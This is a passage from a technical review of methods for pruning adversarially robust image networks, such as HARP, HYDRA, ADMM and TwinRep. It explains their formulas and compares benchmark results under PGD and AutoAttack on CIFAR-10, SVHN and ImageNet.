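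ADMM mattered more in another test, on small pictures of clothing, where simpler methods failed at high pruning rates and ADMM succeeded in the same training time. Ye and colleagues chose which version of each network to report by its loss on the test pictures, which probably raises all of these accuracies slightly.

### Scores that learn from attacks

HYDRA, a method from 2020, freezes the weights of an adversarially trained network and trains a set of importance scores instead. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, write the problem that it solves as

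$$\min_{s} \; \hat L\big(\theta \odot M(s, k)\big)$$

where L̂ is the loss under attack, *s* holds one score per parameter, and *M* gives a one to the *k* highest scores and a zero to the rest. The scores can take any value, so training can change them in small steps. The size limit always holds, because *M* never keeps more than *k* parameters.

One obstacle remains. A small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it is, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. HYDRA uses a straight-through estimator: it computes the loss with the real mask of zeros and ones, but when it computes the gradient it treats *M* as if it passed the scores on unchanged. The update for the score of weight *j* is then

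$$s_j \leftarrow s_j - \eta\, g_j\, \theta_j$$

where η is the step size and *g<sub>j</sub>* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the masked weight. The product −*g<sub>j</sub>*θ<sub>j</sub> is also the first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight were removed. With simple gradient steps, a learned score is therefore a running total of such estimates, each made on freshly attacked pictures. If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.2, removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1, so its score rises. A weight that the mask has already removed still has a gradient and can come back.

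The estimate is crude, since removing a weight is a large change and the gradient describes only a small one, but it still helps. In *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2023) tested VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, removing individual weights until the networks reached 99% sparsity. Accuracy under PGD was 41.5% with HYDRA and 37.5% with ADMM.

### A learned rate for each layer

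HYDRA removes the same share of every layer. HARP, Zhao and Wressnegger's own method, learns a separate rate for each layer together with the scores. If the network as a whole should keep a share *a<sub>t</sub>* of its parameters, layer *l* keeps

$$a_l = (1 - a_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-r_l}} + a_{\min}, \qquad a_{\min} = 0.1\, a_t$$

where *r<sub>l</sub>* is a number that training can move freely. The formula turns any value of *r<sub>l</sub>* into a share between the floor and 100%. If the network should keep 10%, the floor is 1%. A layer with *r* = −3 then keeps 0.99 × 0.0474 + 0.01, or about 5.7%. With 36,864 weights, it would keep about 2,100. A layer with *r* = −2.3 keeps exactly its even share of 10%, and one with *r* = 3 keeps 95%.

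Nothing in this formula makes the layers add up to the target, so HARP adds a second loss:

$$L_{\text{size}} = \max\Big\{\frac{\text{parameters kept}}{a_t \cdot \text{all parameters}} - 1,\; 0\Big\}$$

In HARP, a network pruned to 15% of its original size when the target is 10% has a size loss of 0.5. The loss is zero once the network reaches the target, so pruning further does not lower it. HARP multiplies this loss by a factor that starts low and rises in steps until the network is small enough. The network therefore first adapts to attacks, then shrinks, and finally recovers at its new size. When Zhao and Wressnegger made the steps too small, one network never reached its target. HARP enforces its size limit through a penalty that needs tuning, whereas HYDRA's pruning method guarantees that its limit is met.

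Zhao and Wressnegger learned only the rates, only the scores, or both to find out which helps more. When they learned only the rates, the scores stayed proportional to the pretrained weights. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, both clean and under PGD.

| Network and sparsity | Rates only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 99% | 76.2% / 46.7% | 65.1% / 39.8% | 78.5% / 48.7% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 76.4% / 46.6% | 72.1% / 43.7% | 80.3% / 50.4% |
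| VGG-16, 99.9% | 36.8% / 28.0% | 50.3% / 34.0% | 59.1% / 37.4% |
| ResNet-18, 99.9% | 41.7% / 27.5% | 57.7% / 35.9% | 64.0% / 39.4% |

At 99% sparsity, how much to prune from each layer mattered more than which weights to prune. The choice of weights mattered more only at 99.9%, far beyond what a carmaker would attempt.

At 99.9% sparsity, BCS-P, another robust pruning method, left only two of the 1,728 weights in a VGG-16's first layer, and the network did no better than guessing. HARP's minimum for each layer would not have prevented this by itself, since at that sparsity it guarantees only 0.01% of a layer's weights, which is less than one weight here. HARP avoided the collapse because it learned to keep more of the first layers.

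Learning the pruning rates under attack may not be necessary for small images. LAMP, a formula from ordinary pruning, sets each layer's rate from the weights alone. Using LAMP's rates in HYDRA raised the VGG-16's accuracy under PGD at 99% sparsity from 41.5% to 48.0%, almost level with HARP. On ImageNet, the same change lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 12.4% to 9.7%, while HARP reached 14.7%. A driving network has more in common with the ImageNet case, so a ready-made formula may not be enough for it.

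### HARP on whole channels

For channel pruning, HARP's size loss counts operations instead of parameters, and each input channel gets one score, initially the sum of the absolute values of its weights. In ResNets, a layer on a shortcut uses the same pruning rate as the layer that shares its input. Both layers then keep the same number of channels, but they must also keep the same channels for the pruned ones to be deleted.

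HARP's advantage is smaller when whole channels are pruned. In Zhao and Wressnegger's CIFAR-10 charts, ADMM performs about as well as HARP with as few as a quarter of the original operations, and falls behind only at a tenth and a twentieth. A plausible reason is that a channel's score averages over hundreds of weights, which leaves less room for the methods to differ.

They left the competitor ANP-VS out of the comparison because they found a mistake in its published code. The code rescales each picture's pixel values to average zero, which puts many of them outside the range from 0 to 1, but then clips the attack to that range. This made the attack much weaker than intended.

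| Pixel scaling in ANP-VS | Operations kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 28% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Corrected | 26% | 76.3% | 31.1% |

Joint methods are especially vulnerable to errors caused by a weak attack because they use the same attack to train the weights, choose the mask and often test the result. A weak attack makes the problem easier at each of these stages, so the test doesn't reveal the error.

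### Masks that train with the weights

ADMM, HYDRA and HARP all work in stages and, in the tests above, start from a large network that has already been adversarially trained. In 2021, Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues from BMW and two German universities removed the stages in *Adversarial Robust Model Compression using In-Train Pruning*. Their method starts from random weights and trains the weights and the mask together.

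Each input channel has a trainable number *M*, which the method turns into a mask entry:

$$m = \text{round}\big(0.5\tanh(M) + 0.5\big)$$

The expression inside the brackets lies between 0 and 1. It is about 0.6 for *M* = 0.2, so the channel is kept, and about 0.4 for *M* = −0.2, so the channel is removed. As in HYDRA, a straight-through estimator skips the rounding when it computes the gradient, but the gradient of tanh remains. That gradient is about a hundred times smaller at *M* = 3 than at *M* = 0, so a channel whose *M* has grown large is hard to remove later. Vemparala and colleagues penalize large values of *M* to keep early decisions from becoming permanent.

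The size limit enters through what they call the hardware loss:

$$L_{\text{HW}} = \max\Big\{\frac{\text{operations now}}{\text{operations of the full network}} - \psi^*,\; 0\Big\}$$

where ψ* is the target share. At 45% of the original operations and a target of 30%, this loss is 0.15. Vemparala and colleagues multiply it by 50 for such strict targets and add the result to the ordinary loss.

The gradient of the hardware loss is proportional to the number of operations each channel requires. The layer of 231 million operations in the earlier example has 64 input channels, so each accounts for about 3.6 million. On a grid half as wide and half as high, each would account for 0.9 million. The gradient toward removing a channel is therefore four times as large in the first layer, even though both layers have the same number of weights. HARP's parameter count would not distinguish the two layers,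 so HARP also has to count operations when it prunes channels. Neither loss includes measured latency.

Training then proceeds in this order:

1. For each batch, the program adds random noise within the budget of 8/255 and takes one FGSM step, using the network as currently masked.
2. It updates the weights and the numbers *M* on the attacked pictures. The zeros and ones in the mask stay as they are.
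3. Between epochs 20 and 240 of the 300, it updates *M* at regular intervals with the hardware loss included, and rounds *M* to get a new mask.
4. After epoch 240 the mask is final, and only the weights still affect the network.

Because it uses a single attack step, this method needs only two passes through the network for each weight update, whereas ten-step PGD needs about eleven. HARP's 220 epochs, including the initial training, therefore require roughly four times as much computation as this method's 300 epochs on the same network. However, one step approximates the worst attack less accurately than ten.

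Vemparala and colleagues compared their method with one that uses reinforcement learning to search for pruning rates, then fine-tunes the network on adversarial images for 30 epochs. They tested both with 20-step PGD. Each table cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD.

| Network | Operations kept | Masks trained with the weights | Search, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 100% | 81.52% / 40.65% | – |
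| ResNet20 | 70% | 80.63% / 39.27% | 78.89% / 40.39% |
| ResNet20 | 50% | 80.32% / 40.14% | 77.11% / 39.65% |
| ResNet20 | 30% | 72.88% / 34.33% | 66.97% / 33.89% |
| ResNet56 | 100% | 84.03% / 38.45% | – |
| ResNet56 | 70% | 84.52% / 36.91% | 82.78% / 42.47% |
| ResNet56 | 50% | 84.56% / 36.78% | 81.88% / 41.78% |
| ResNet56 | 30% | 83.40% / 36.89% | 74.75% / 36.95% |

When pruned to 30% of its original operations, ResNet56 lost only 0.63 points of clean accuracy and 1.56 points of accuracy under attack, while ResNet20 lost 8.64 and 6.32. ResNet56 has almost three times as many layers, so it probably had more channels to spare. ResNet20 lost little accuracy at 50% of operations and dropped sharply only when pruned further.

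The improvement over the search program is almost entirely in clean accuracy. Vemparala and colleagues describe the two methods as similarly robust, but at 70% and 50% of operations the search program's ResNet56 was about five points more resistant. It was also more resistant than the unpruned network, which suggests that the unpruned network was not as robust as it could have been. The small loss at 30% is therefore measured from a low starting point. An unpruned ResNet20 was also more resistant, at 40.65%, than the ResNet56 cut to 30%, which needs about as many operations.

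In the same experiments, removing whole channels from ResNet20 reduced its robustness more than removing single weights or kernels. At 30% of operations, its accuracy under PGD was 38.59% with weights removed, 38.64% with kernels removed, and 34.33% with channels removed. For ResNet56, the difference between removing weights and removing channels was less than two points.

### Weight products and distillation

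TwinRep, a method from 2023, encourages pruning through the way it represents weights. It writes each weight as a product of two trainable numbers, *w* = *ab*, and runs adversarial training on both. After training, it multiplies each pair into a single weight, so the finished network needs no extra operations.

Writing each weight *w* as a product *ab* changes how it trains. A gradient step of size η on *a* and *b* changes *w* by about −η*g*(*a*² + *b*²). If *w* = 1 with *a* = *b* = 1, the change is −2η*g*. If *w* = 0.04 with *a* = *b* = 0.2, it is −0.08η*g*, which is 25 times smaller. Small weights therefore tend to stay small while large ones adapt quickly. Applying the usual squared penalty to *a* and *b* amounts to penalising the absolute value of *w*, because *a*² + *b*² can't be smaller than 2|*w*|. This drives weak weights all the way to zero. Training then divides the weights to keep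 from those to remove more clearly, without a separate search for the mask.

PwoA, from 2022, uses no attacked pictures while it prunes. It starts from a network that already resists attack, called the teacher, and trains the pruned network, called the student, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on clean pictures. For one traffic light, the teacher might give 70% to red and 25% to amber, which gives the student more information than the label "red" does. This technique is called distillation, and using it with clean pictures avoids the computation needed to generate attacks.

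PwoA's weakness is that a student can match the teacher's 70% exactly on a clean picture and still change its answer much faster than the teacher when the pixels change. PwoA also adds a penalty that discourages hidden layers from carrying details of the picture that the label doesn't require, but this controls such sensitivity only indirectly. The method seems to lose much of its robustness under heavy pruning. *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity* (Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) reports that the accuracy of a ResNet-18 pruned with PwoA fell under AutoAttack from 44.8% at about 50% sparsity to 28.6% at about 90%, while TwinRep's fell by little more than a point.

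### Measuring each layer's sensitivity

Bai and colleagues set the layer rates by a direct measurement instead of learning them. They attack a set of training pictures and record the loss. Then they change the weights of one layer at a time, within a small limit and in the direction that raises this loss most. The rise is the layer's sensitivity, and layers with low sensitivity lose more channels:

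$$p_l = \min\Big\{ r_g \,\frac{1/(\text{sensitivity}_l + \delta)}{\sum_j 1/(\text{sensitivity}_j + \delta)},\; r_{\max} \Big\}$$

Here *p<sub>l</sub>* is the share of channels that layer *l* loses, *r<sub>g</sub>* sets the overall amount of pruning, *r*<sub>max</sub> is a cap, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

For three layers with sensitivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the fractions are about 57%, 29% and 14%. Bai and colleagues call *r<sub>g</sub>* the global pruning ratio, but with *r<sub>g</sub>* = 0.5 the layers would lose 29%, 14% and 7% of their channels, or 17% on average instead of 50%. To remove half the channels on average, *r<sub>g</sub>* would have to be 1.5, and the first layer would then lose 86% if the cap allowed it. The sensitivity measurement is also indirect, because it tests how the network reacts to small changes in weights, and deleting a channel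 is a large change.

Within each layer, the method removes the channels with the lowest ordinary scores. It then fine-tunes the network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances the loss on clean images against the change in output under attack. Bai and colleagues varied the score and the training separately. These are their results on CIFAR-10, with accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

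| What varied | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|
| Score: weight size | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| Score: estimated change in loss | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| Score: LAMP | 48.0% | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuning: TRADES | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuning: MART | 40.5% | 46.6% |
| Fine-tuning: PGD | 30.5% | 37.1% |

The networks in the upper half lost 53% and 58% of their operations, and those in the lower half lost 74% and 80%. Within each half, the choice of score changed the result by about two points at most, while the choice of adversarial training changed it by 14 to 21 points.

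The absolute accuracies are less trustworthy. The VGG-16's 55.4% is ten points above the 45.1% that Piras and colleagues measured for an unpruned VGG-16 trained with TRADES. Bai and colleagues' unpruned ResNet, which has 92.3% clean accuracy, also retains 11.0% under AutoAttack, although normally trained networks usually fall to almost zero at this budget. Either the networks had more adversarial training than the paper makes clear, or the attack was weaker than it should have been.

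A test on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, shows how much the layer rates contribute beyond fine-tuning on attacked pictures. Bai and colleagues removed about three quarters of a ResNet-50's operations, using the estimated change in loss as the score. Adding some attacked pictures to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy under PGD from 7.5% to 21.3%. With sensitivity-based layer rates as well, accuracy reached 25.3%, but that network kept slightly more operations, so the rates contributed at most four points.

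HARP's results fit this pattern fairly well, although its learned scores made a large difference at 99.9% sparsity, where almost every weight is removed. At 90%, HARP performed about as well as MAD, which scores weights by the second derivatives of the loss under attack. A VGG-16 had 50.9% accuracy under PGD with HARP and 51.8% with MAD. Halving a network's operations falls in the milder range, where a simple score, sensible layer rates and thorough adversarial fine-tuning should give most of the benefit.

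### Steadier scores

Learned scores have a weakness at the cutoff. If two channels have scores of 0.501 and 0.499 and only one can stay, a change of 0.002 swaps them, and the loss may jump. S2AP, the 2025 method of Piras and colleagues, looks for scores that still give a good mask after such small changes:

$$\min_{s} \; \max_{\|d_l\| \le \gamma \|s_l\|} \; \hat L\big(\theta \odot M(s + d, k)\big)$$

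The change *d* is a second attack, on the scores instead of the pictures. For every batch, the program attacks the pictures, takes one step that changes the scores to raise the loss, and shrinks that change in any layer where it exceeds the limit γ, which is between 0.1% and 0.75% of the size of the layer's scores. It then computes the gradient at the changed scores, uses it to update the scores, and removes the change. The procedure works with any method that learns scores, including HYDRA and HARP.

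The extra step lengthened the pruning stage by 6 to 23%. S2AP also changes the fine-tuning after pruning by training the remaining weights to withstand small harmful changes in their values.

Piras and colleagues tested S2AP mostly on single weights, but they also report channel pruning on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Network | Operations kept | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
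|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1/4 | 49.60% | 50.36% | 49.32% | 50.85% |
| ResNet-18 | 1/15 | 48.28% | 48.63% | 38.69% | 39.79% |
| VGG-16 | 1/4 | 47.37% | 48.18% | 47.02% | 47.33% |
| VGG-16 | 1/15 | 37.38% | 37.17% | 33.15% | 34.53% |

S2AP helped in seven of the eight cases, by 0.9 points on average. The table omits clean accuracies and the spread over repeated runs. In the tests on single weights, repeated runs often differed by half a point or more, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Piras and colleagues also chose γ based on the robust accuracy it gave, which favours S2AP a little.

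Part of the gain may come from the new fine-tuning rather than the steadier mask. In tests that pruned single weights, Piras and colleagues also measured the masks before fine-tuning. On a VGG-16 pruned with HARP at 99% sparsity, S2AP raised robust accuracy from 24.2% to 36.4%. After adversarial fine-tuning, the two versions reached 41.4% and 42.0%, so the gap shrank from about 12 points to 0.6.

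HYDRA's results for channel pruning also conflict with earlier ones. In the table, HYDRA nearly matches HARP when both keep a quarter of the operations. But Zhao and Wressnegger, who also worked on S2AP, had reported that HYDRA seriously damages networks when it removes channels, even if half the operations remain. Vemparala and colleagues likewise list a channel-pruned VGG-16 from HYDRA with only 52.9% clean accuracy and 38.0% under PGD, while their own smaller VGG-16 reached 82.5% and 38.4%. None of the papers explains the difference. A different setup or attack may be the reason, since the unpruned VGG-16 in S2AP has 45.1% robust accuracy, less than all four versions that kept a quarter of the operations. The comparison between versions with and without S2AP is more reliable than any of the absolute values.

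## How much resistance robust pruning keeps under the same strong attack

Published robust accuracies are a poor basis for choosing a robust pruning method because they come from different attacks on differently trained networks. Piras and colleagues catalogued 26 methods in a survey posted in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025, and also tested the methods under a single attack. They counted 11 with usable code, but their result tables name only ten. All ten can remove single weights, and four can also remove whole filters: ADMM, HARP, PwoA and TwinRep.

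Piras and colleagues used each method to prune a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They tested three sparsities for each kind of pruning, for a total of 168 networks, some of which never trained properly. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255 on the complete test set. SR-GKP, the method with suspiciously high accuracy under a three-step attack, is missing because its code was one of two packages that they could not repair or adapt to these networks.

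### Four ways to remove filters

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after filter pruning.

| Network and method | Unpruned | 50% sparsity | 75% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TwinRep | – | 45.58% | 45.21% | 44.30% |
| ResNet-18, HARP | 49.48% | 42.73% | 42.09% | 41.59% |
| ResNet-18, ADMM | 44.42% | 42.68% | 40.79% | 37.30% |
| ResNet-18, PwoA | 49.48% | 44.79% | 37.85% | 28.56% |
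| VGG-16, TwinRep | – | 43.13% | 42.77% | 42.14% |
| VGG-16, HARP | 45.09% | 40.01% | 39.14% | 35.62% |
| VGG-16, ADMM | 41.59% | 39.67% | 37.74% | 31.79% |
| VGG-16, PwoA | 45.09% | 30.15% | 24.91% | 18.39% |

TwinRep has the highest robust accuracy in every column, but the table doesn't show how much resistance it lost, because TwinRep prunes during training and never produces a finished full-size network to compare with. The other methods' starting networks allow two rough comparisons. TwinRep's ResNet-18 was 1.2 points more resistant than ADMM's starting network at 50% sparsity and 0.1 points less resistant at 90%. It was 3.9 and 5.2 points less resistant than HARP's at the same sparsities. The comparison with ADMM is probably fairer, because the survey lists the same kind of adversarial training for TwinRep and ADMM.

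HARP's ResNet-18 lost 6.75 points at 50% sparsity and only another 1.14 by 90%. A network that runs out of capacity should lose points faster as it shrinks, so most of the loss probably comes from something that happens at every sparsity, such as the fine-tuning.

A later experiment supports this. In *S2AP*, Piras and colleagues reran HARP with TRADES for initial training, pruning and fine-tuning. A ResNet-18 that kept a quarter of its operations was as robust under AutoAttack as the benchmark's unpruned network. With 90% of individual weights removed, HARP reached 49.47%, compared with 45.40% in the benchmark. With 99% removed, it reached only 42.24%, compared with 45.50% in the benchmark. The benchmark therefore holds the attack constant but not the training, and a different training setup can change HARP's result by more than the three points that separate it from TwinRep on ResNet-18.

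PwoA and HARP are easier to compare because they start from the same robust network. At 50% sparsity, PwoA's ResNet-18 was two points more resistant than HARP's and had higher clean accuracy, 83.4% against 77.4%. At 90% sparsity, PwoA's ResNet-18 was 13 points less resistant. PwoA's VGG-16 had already lost a third of its resistance at 50%. PwoA usually relies on clean pictures, which may not be enough when the student is much smaller than the teacher. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (2022), which introduced PwoA, reports better results when some of the pictures are attacked, and in its main comparisons on a large WideResNet, 20% of them are. PwoA's advantage is its speed. When networks were pruned to a quarter of their size, HYDRA and another method needed four to seven times more training time to match the robustness that PwoA reached by training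 on clean pictures.

Bai and colleagues' figures for PwoA and TwinRep match the benchmark's to the decimal, so they probably come from the benchmark and are not a second measurement.

The benchmark reports one accuracy per network, without the spread over repeated runs. In *S2AP*, repeated runs of HARP pruning single weights typically varied by less than half a point, but HYDRA runs on ResNet-18 varied by up to 1.4 points. TwinRep's 0.8-point lead over PwoA at 50% sparsity could therefore be chance, but its 6.5-point lead over HARP on VGG-16 at 90% sparsity almost certainly isn't.

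### House numbers

On SVHN, pruning appears to make HARP's ResNet-18 more robust. The unpruned network had 42.08% robust accuracy, and the pruned ones had 45.82%, 46.80% and 45.25% as sparsity rose. Most likely, the unpruned network was not as robust as it could have been. It may have overfitted to the attacks on its training images, a problem that sparsity can reduce, or the pruned networks may have benefited from their extra epochs of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the unpruned network for the same number of epochs would distinguish between these explanations. HARP's VGG-16 showed the usual loss, from 44.62% unpruned to 39.25% at 90% sparsity.

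TwinRep looks less dependable here. Its ResNet-18 had only 37.33% robust accuracy at 50% sparsity, then 45.28% at 75% and 45.10% at 90%. Removing more filters does not normally make a network eight points more robust, so the run at 50% probably went wrong. HARP's robust accuracy was more than eight points higher at that sparsity. The ADMM filter networks are missing from the SVHN results because Piras and colleagues had to extend the published code to this dataset and had trouble fitting the models, so they draw their conclusions mainly from CIFAR-10.

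### What it costs to remove whole filters

The benchmark tests both kinds of pruning at 90% sparsity, so comparing their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 shows directly how much robustness is lost by removing whole filters instead of scattered weights.

| Method | ResNet-18, weights | ResNet-18, filters | VGG-16, weights | VGG-16, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40% | 41.59% | 42.83% | 35.62% |
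| ADMM | 43.68% | 37.30% | 39.92% | 31.79% |
| PwoA | 45.35% | 28.56% | 30.49% | 18.39% |
| TwinRep | 42.93% | 44.30% | 41.84% | 42.14% |

Every method except TwinRep lost between four and 17 points when it used structured pruning, which makes a network faster on ordinary hardware, instead of pruning single weights. A carmaker who reads only the single-weight results would therefore overestimate how much resistance a network keeps after structured pruning.

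It is strange that TwinRep was more robust with filters removed than with single weights removed. A method that removes single weights can also remove every weight in a filter, so the best network with single weights removed can't be worse than the best one with filters removed. Either TwinRep found a poor solution when removing single weights, or the training runs differed by chance. On SVHN it was slightly more robust with single weights removed, as expected.

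The benchmark's tables compare networks by sparsity and give no operation counts or latencies. TwinRep's filter-pruned networks might keep more of the compute-heavy early layers than HARP's at the same sparsity, and so run more slowly.

### How much PGD had overstated

Many of the original papers tested their pruned networks thoroughly only with PGD. Piras and colleagues compare those published figures with their own AutoAttack results for the same method at the same or a similar sparsity. The table shows some of these comparisons for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. RobustBird chooses its mask before the main training, and FlyingBird changes it during training.

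| Method | Removed | Published, PGD | Benchmark, AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 50%, filters | 45.00% | 42.68% | 2.32 |
| ADMM | 75%, filters | 44.00% | 40.79% | 3.21 |
| TwinRep | 50%, filters | 48.60% | 45.58% | 3.02 |
| FlyingBird | 90%, weights | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 |
| RobustBird | 90%, weights | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| TwinRep | 90%, weights | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |

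The attack may not explain the whole difference, because Piras and colleagues trained these networks themselves and their versions may be worse than the originals. They report that their MAD networks fell about 5 points short of the published results and their RST networks about 15 points short.

Testing one network with both attacks avoids this problem. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), an unpruned WideResNet-28-10 trained on single-step attacks had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255 and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Single-step training may have made this gap unusually large, but even a long PGD attack can miss many errors.

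The overstatement often has little effect on how the methods rank. For a VGG-16 with 99% of its individual weights removed, the benchmark's AutoAttack results are 42.0% with HARP, 35.6% with HYDRA and 31.3% with ADMM. All three are about six points below the PGD results that Zhao and Wressnegger reported in 2023, so the gaps between them hardly changed. Small leads are less reliable. At 90% sparsity, TwinRep was 0.2 points ahead of RobustBird under PGD but 0.4 points behind under AutoAttack.

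AutoAttack may miss errors. Cinà et al. (2025) compared gradient-based attacks in *AttackBench* and recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones, which can give overly optimistic results. The benchmark's accuracies under AutoAttack are best read as upper limits on these networks' resistance.

### A simple rival with better layer rates

With 99% of individual weights removed, only HARP and FlyingBird kept more than 40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Piras and colleagues suppose that this is because both methods find a suitable sparsity for each layer. To test how much layer rates alone help, they removed the smallest weights from adversarially trained networks, first without layer-specific rates and then with rates from the LAMP formula, which takes almost no computation. The results appear here alongside HARP's from the main benchmark.

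| Network and sparsity | Smallest weights | Smallest weights, LAMP rates | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 90% | 39.69% | 42.19% | 45.40% |
| ResNet-18, 95% | 37.57% | 39.94% | 45.69% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 30.04% | 36.98% | 45.50% |
| VGG-16, 90% | 35.54% | 40.12% | 42.83% |
| VGG-16, 95% | 32.47% | 37.81% | 41.21% |
| VGG-16, 99% | 27.52% | 33.07% | 42.02% |

LAMP's rates added between 2.4 and 6.9 points, and with them the simplest score beat two to five of the ten elaborate methods, depending on the network and the sparsity. The wins over MAD and RST are weaker evidence, since Piras and colleagues couldn't reproduce those two methods properly, but at 90% sparsity on VGG-16 the simple score also beat ADMM and PwoA. The survey found that papers on robust pruning rarely make this comparison, so their readers can't tell whether the extra complexity helps.

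HARP still led by about three points at 90% sparsity and by nearly nine at 99%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, it beat HYDRA, which uses uniform pruning rates, by two to three points. At 90% sparsity, HARP's robust accuracy was 23.35% and HYDRA's was 21.36%, compared with scores of over 40% on small pictures.

Piras and colleagues ran the LAMP test only on single weights. The filter results fit the same explanation, because TwinRep and HARP may remove different shares from different layers, while ADMM and PwoA treat all layers alike. When sparsity on ResNet-18 rose from 50 to 90%, TwinRep and HARP lost about one point each, ADMM lost five and PwoA lost 16. But these methods also differ in how they train, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the layer pruning rates.

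### Why the order changes with the budget

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one perturbation budget. To measure it at other budgets, Piras and colleagues also used FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each picture. One run gives a curve of robust accuracy across budgets, because a correctly classified picture counts as robust at every budget below its smallest successful change. They tuned the attack separately for each network on 2,048 pictures and ran it on the rest.

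Suppose two networks classify the same ten pictures. Network A gets eight right, and an attacker needs changes of 5, 6, 7, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 11 (out of 255) to fool it on those eight. Network B gets six right, but the attacker needs changes of 3, 9, 12, 13, 14 and 15.

| Budget | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 80% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 80% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 30% |

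These two networks would appear equally robust if tested only at 8/255, although one is far better against weak attackers and the other against strong ones.

The real curves for single-weight pruning on CIFAR-10 cross in the same way. HARP was the most robust of three leading methods at small attack budgets, FlyingBird usually led only in a narrow window around 8/255, and HYDRA led at larger budgets. The curves cross partly because they start at different heights. At 90% sparsity, the ResNet-18s had clean accuracies of 83.4% with HARP, 80.7% with FlyingBird and 76.7% with HYDRA, so HYDRA could overtake the others only by losing fewer pictures as the budget grew. Adversarial training can trade correct answers on difficult pictures for a wider safety margin on easy ones, and the methods seem to make this trade differently.

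FlyingBird's narrow lead is at the budget researchers use to train and rank these networks. A carmaker who expects smaller changes to the camera image might prefer HARP. However, FMN is a single gradient-based attack, so the curve is too high wherever FMN fails to find the smallest change that fools the network.

### Methods that came later

Developers can add new methods to the benchmark's public leaderboard by running the shared test code and submitting their results, which Piras and colleagues check before updating the ranking. A method's own paper may use different training or compare against weaker methods, so its claims can't be compared directly with the benchmark's results. For pruning single weights, S2AP's reported gains of 0.3 to 1.3 points over HARP and HYDRA on CIFAR-10 do at least come from tests that used the same attacks on each method.

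Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, accept that pruned networks remain less robust than full ones and try to make up the loss by combining several. They prune one robust network with four different importance scores and partly different training pictures, which gives several smaller networks with different weaknesses. Then they pick a small team whose members rarely fail together. Their measure of this diversity is

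$$RD = 1 - \frac{p_{\text{two}}}{p_{\text{one}}}$$

where *p*<sub>one</sub> is the chance that an attack fools a randomly chosen member and *p*<sub>two</sub> the chance that it fools two randomly chosen members at once. If attacks fool each member on half the pictures, independently of the others, RD is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If all members fail on the same pictures, RD is zero.

To save time, the system runs more members only when needed. Jung and Song claim better robustness than existing robust pruning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and up to 1.86 times faster inference. In a car, the slowest case matters more than the typical one because the computer must finish before a deadline, and an attacked image may well require every member.

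### A pruned large network or a small one trained directly

An engineer who wants a small robust network could adversarially train one from the start instead of pruning a larger one. In 2019, Ye and colleagues compared the two approaches on equal terms by pruning every layer equally, so that the pruned ResNet had exactly the same shape and operation count as a narrower one. The table compares their ADMM results on CIFAR-10 with those of small networks trained directly, listing clean accuracy first and accuracy under PGD second.

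| Share of filters | Small network, trained directly | Pruned from full width |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 77.3% / 47.3% | 81.8% / 48.0% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% / 45.0% | 78.9% / 47.2% |
| 1/8 | 71.2% / 42.5% | 71.8% / 42.9% |
| 1/16 | 57.2% / 34.4% | 64.2% / 38.0% |

Pruning did better at every size, by 0.4 to 3.6 points under attack. At half and quarter width, the sizes a carmaker would consider, the gains were 0.7 and 2.2 points. The comparison was reasonably fair, because Ye and colleagues trained the small networks for 300 epochs, or 600 if the loss was still falling. But the gains vary erratically from one size to the next, and the half-width network has no better clean accuracy than the quarter-width one, so differences of a point probably mean little.

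Ye and colleagues argue that small networks get stuck early in adversarial training. The clearest evidence comes from handwritten digits, where their smallest network reached only 11.35% accuracy, a collapse similar to the one Mądry and colleagues saw. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting its initial weights, with several optimisers and ten runs each, and only two combinations ever avoided the collapse. Pruning a network eight times as wide down to the same size gave 97.3% clean accuracy and 92.2% under PGD. A network this small can evidently represent a robust solution that ordinary training rarely finds.

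If that is right, the starting network doesn't have to be very large, and the ResNet results support this. The network pruned to a sixteenth of the full width had 38.0% accuracy under PGD when it started at full width and 37.9% when it started at an eighth of full width. For the digits, starting from the widest network was worse than starting from one half as wide, 87.8% against 92.2%.

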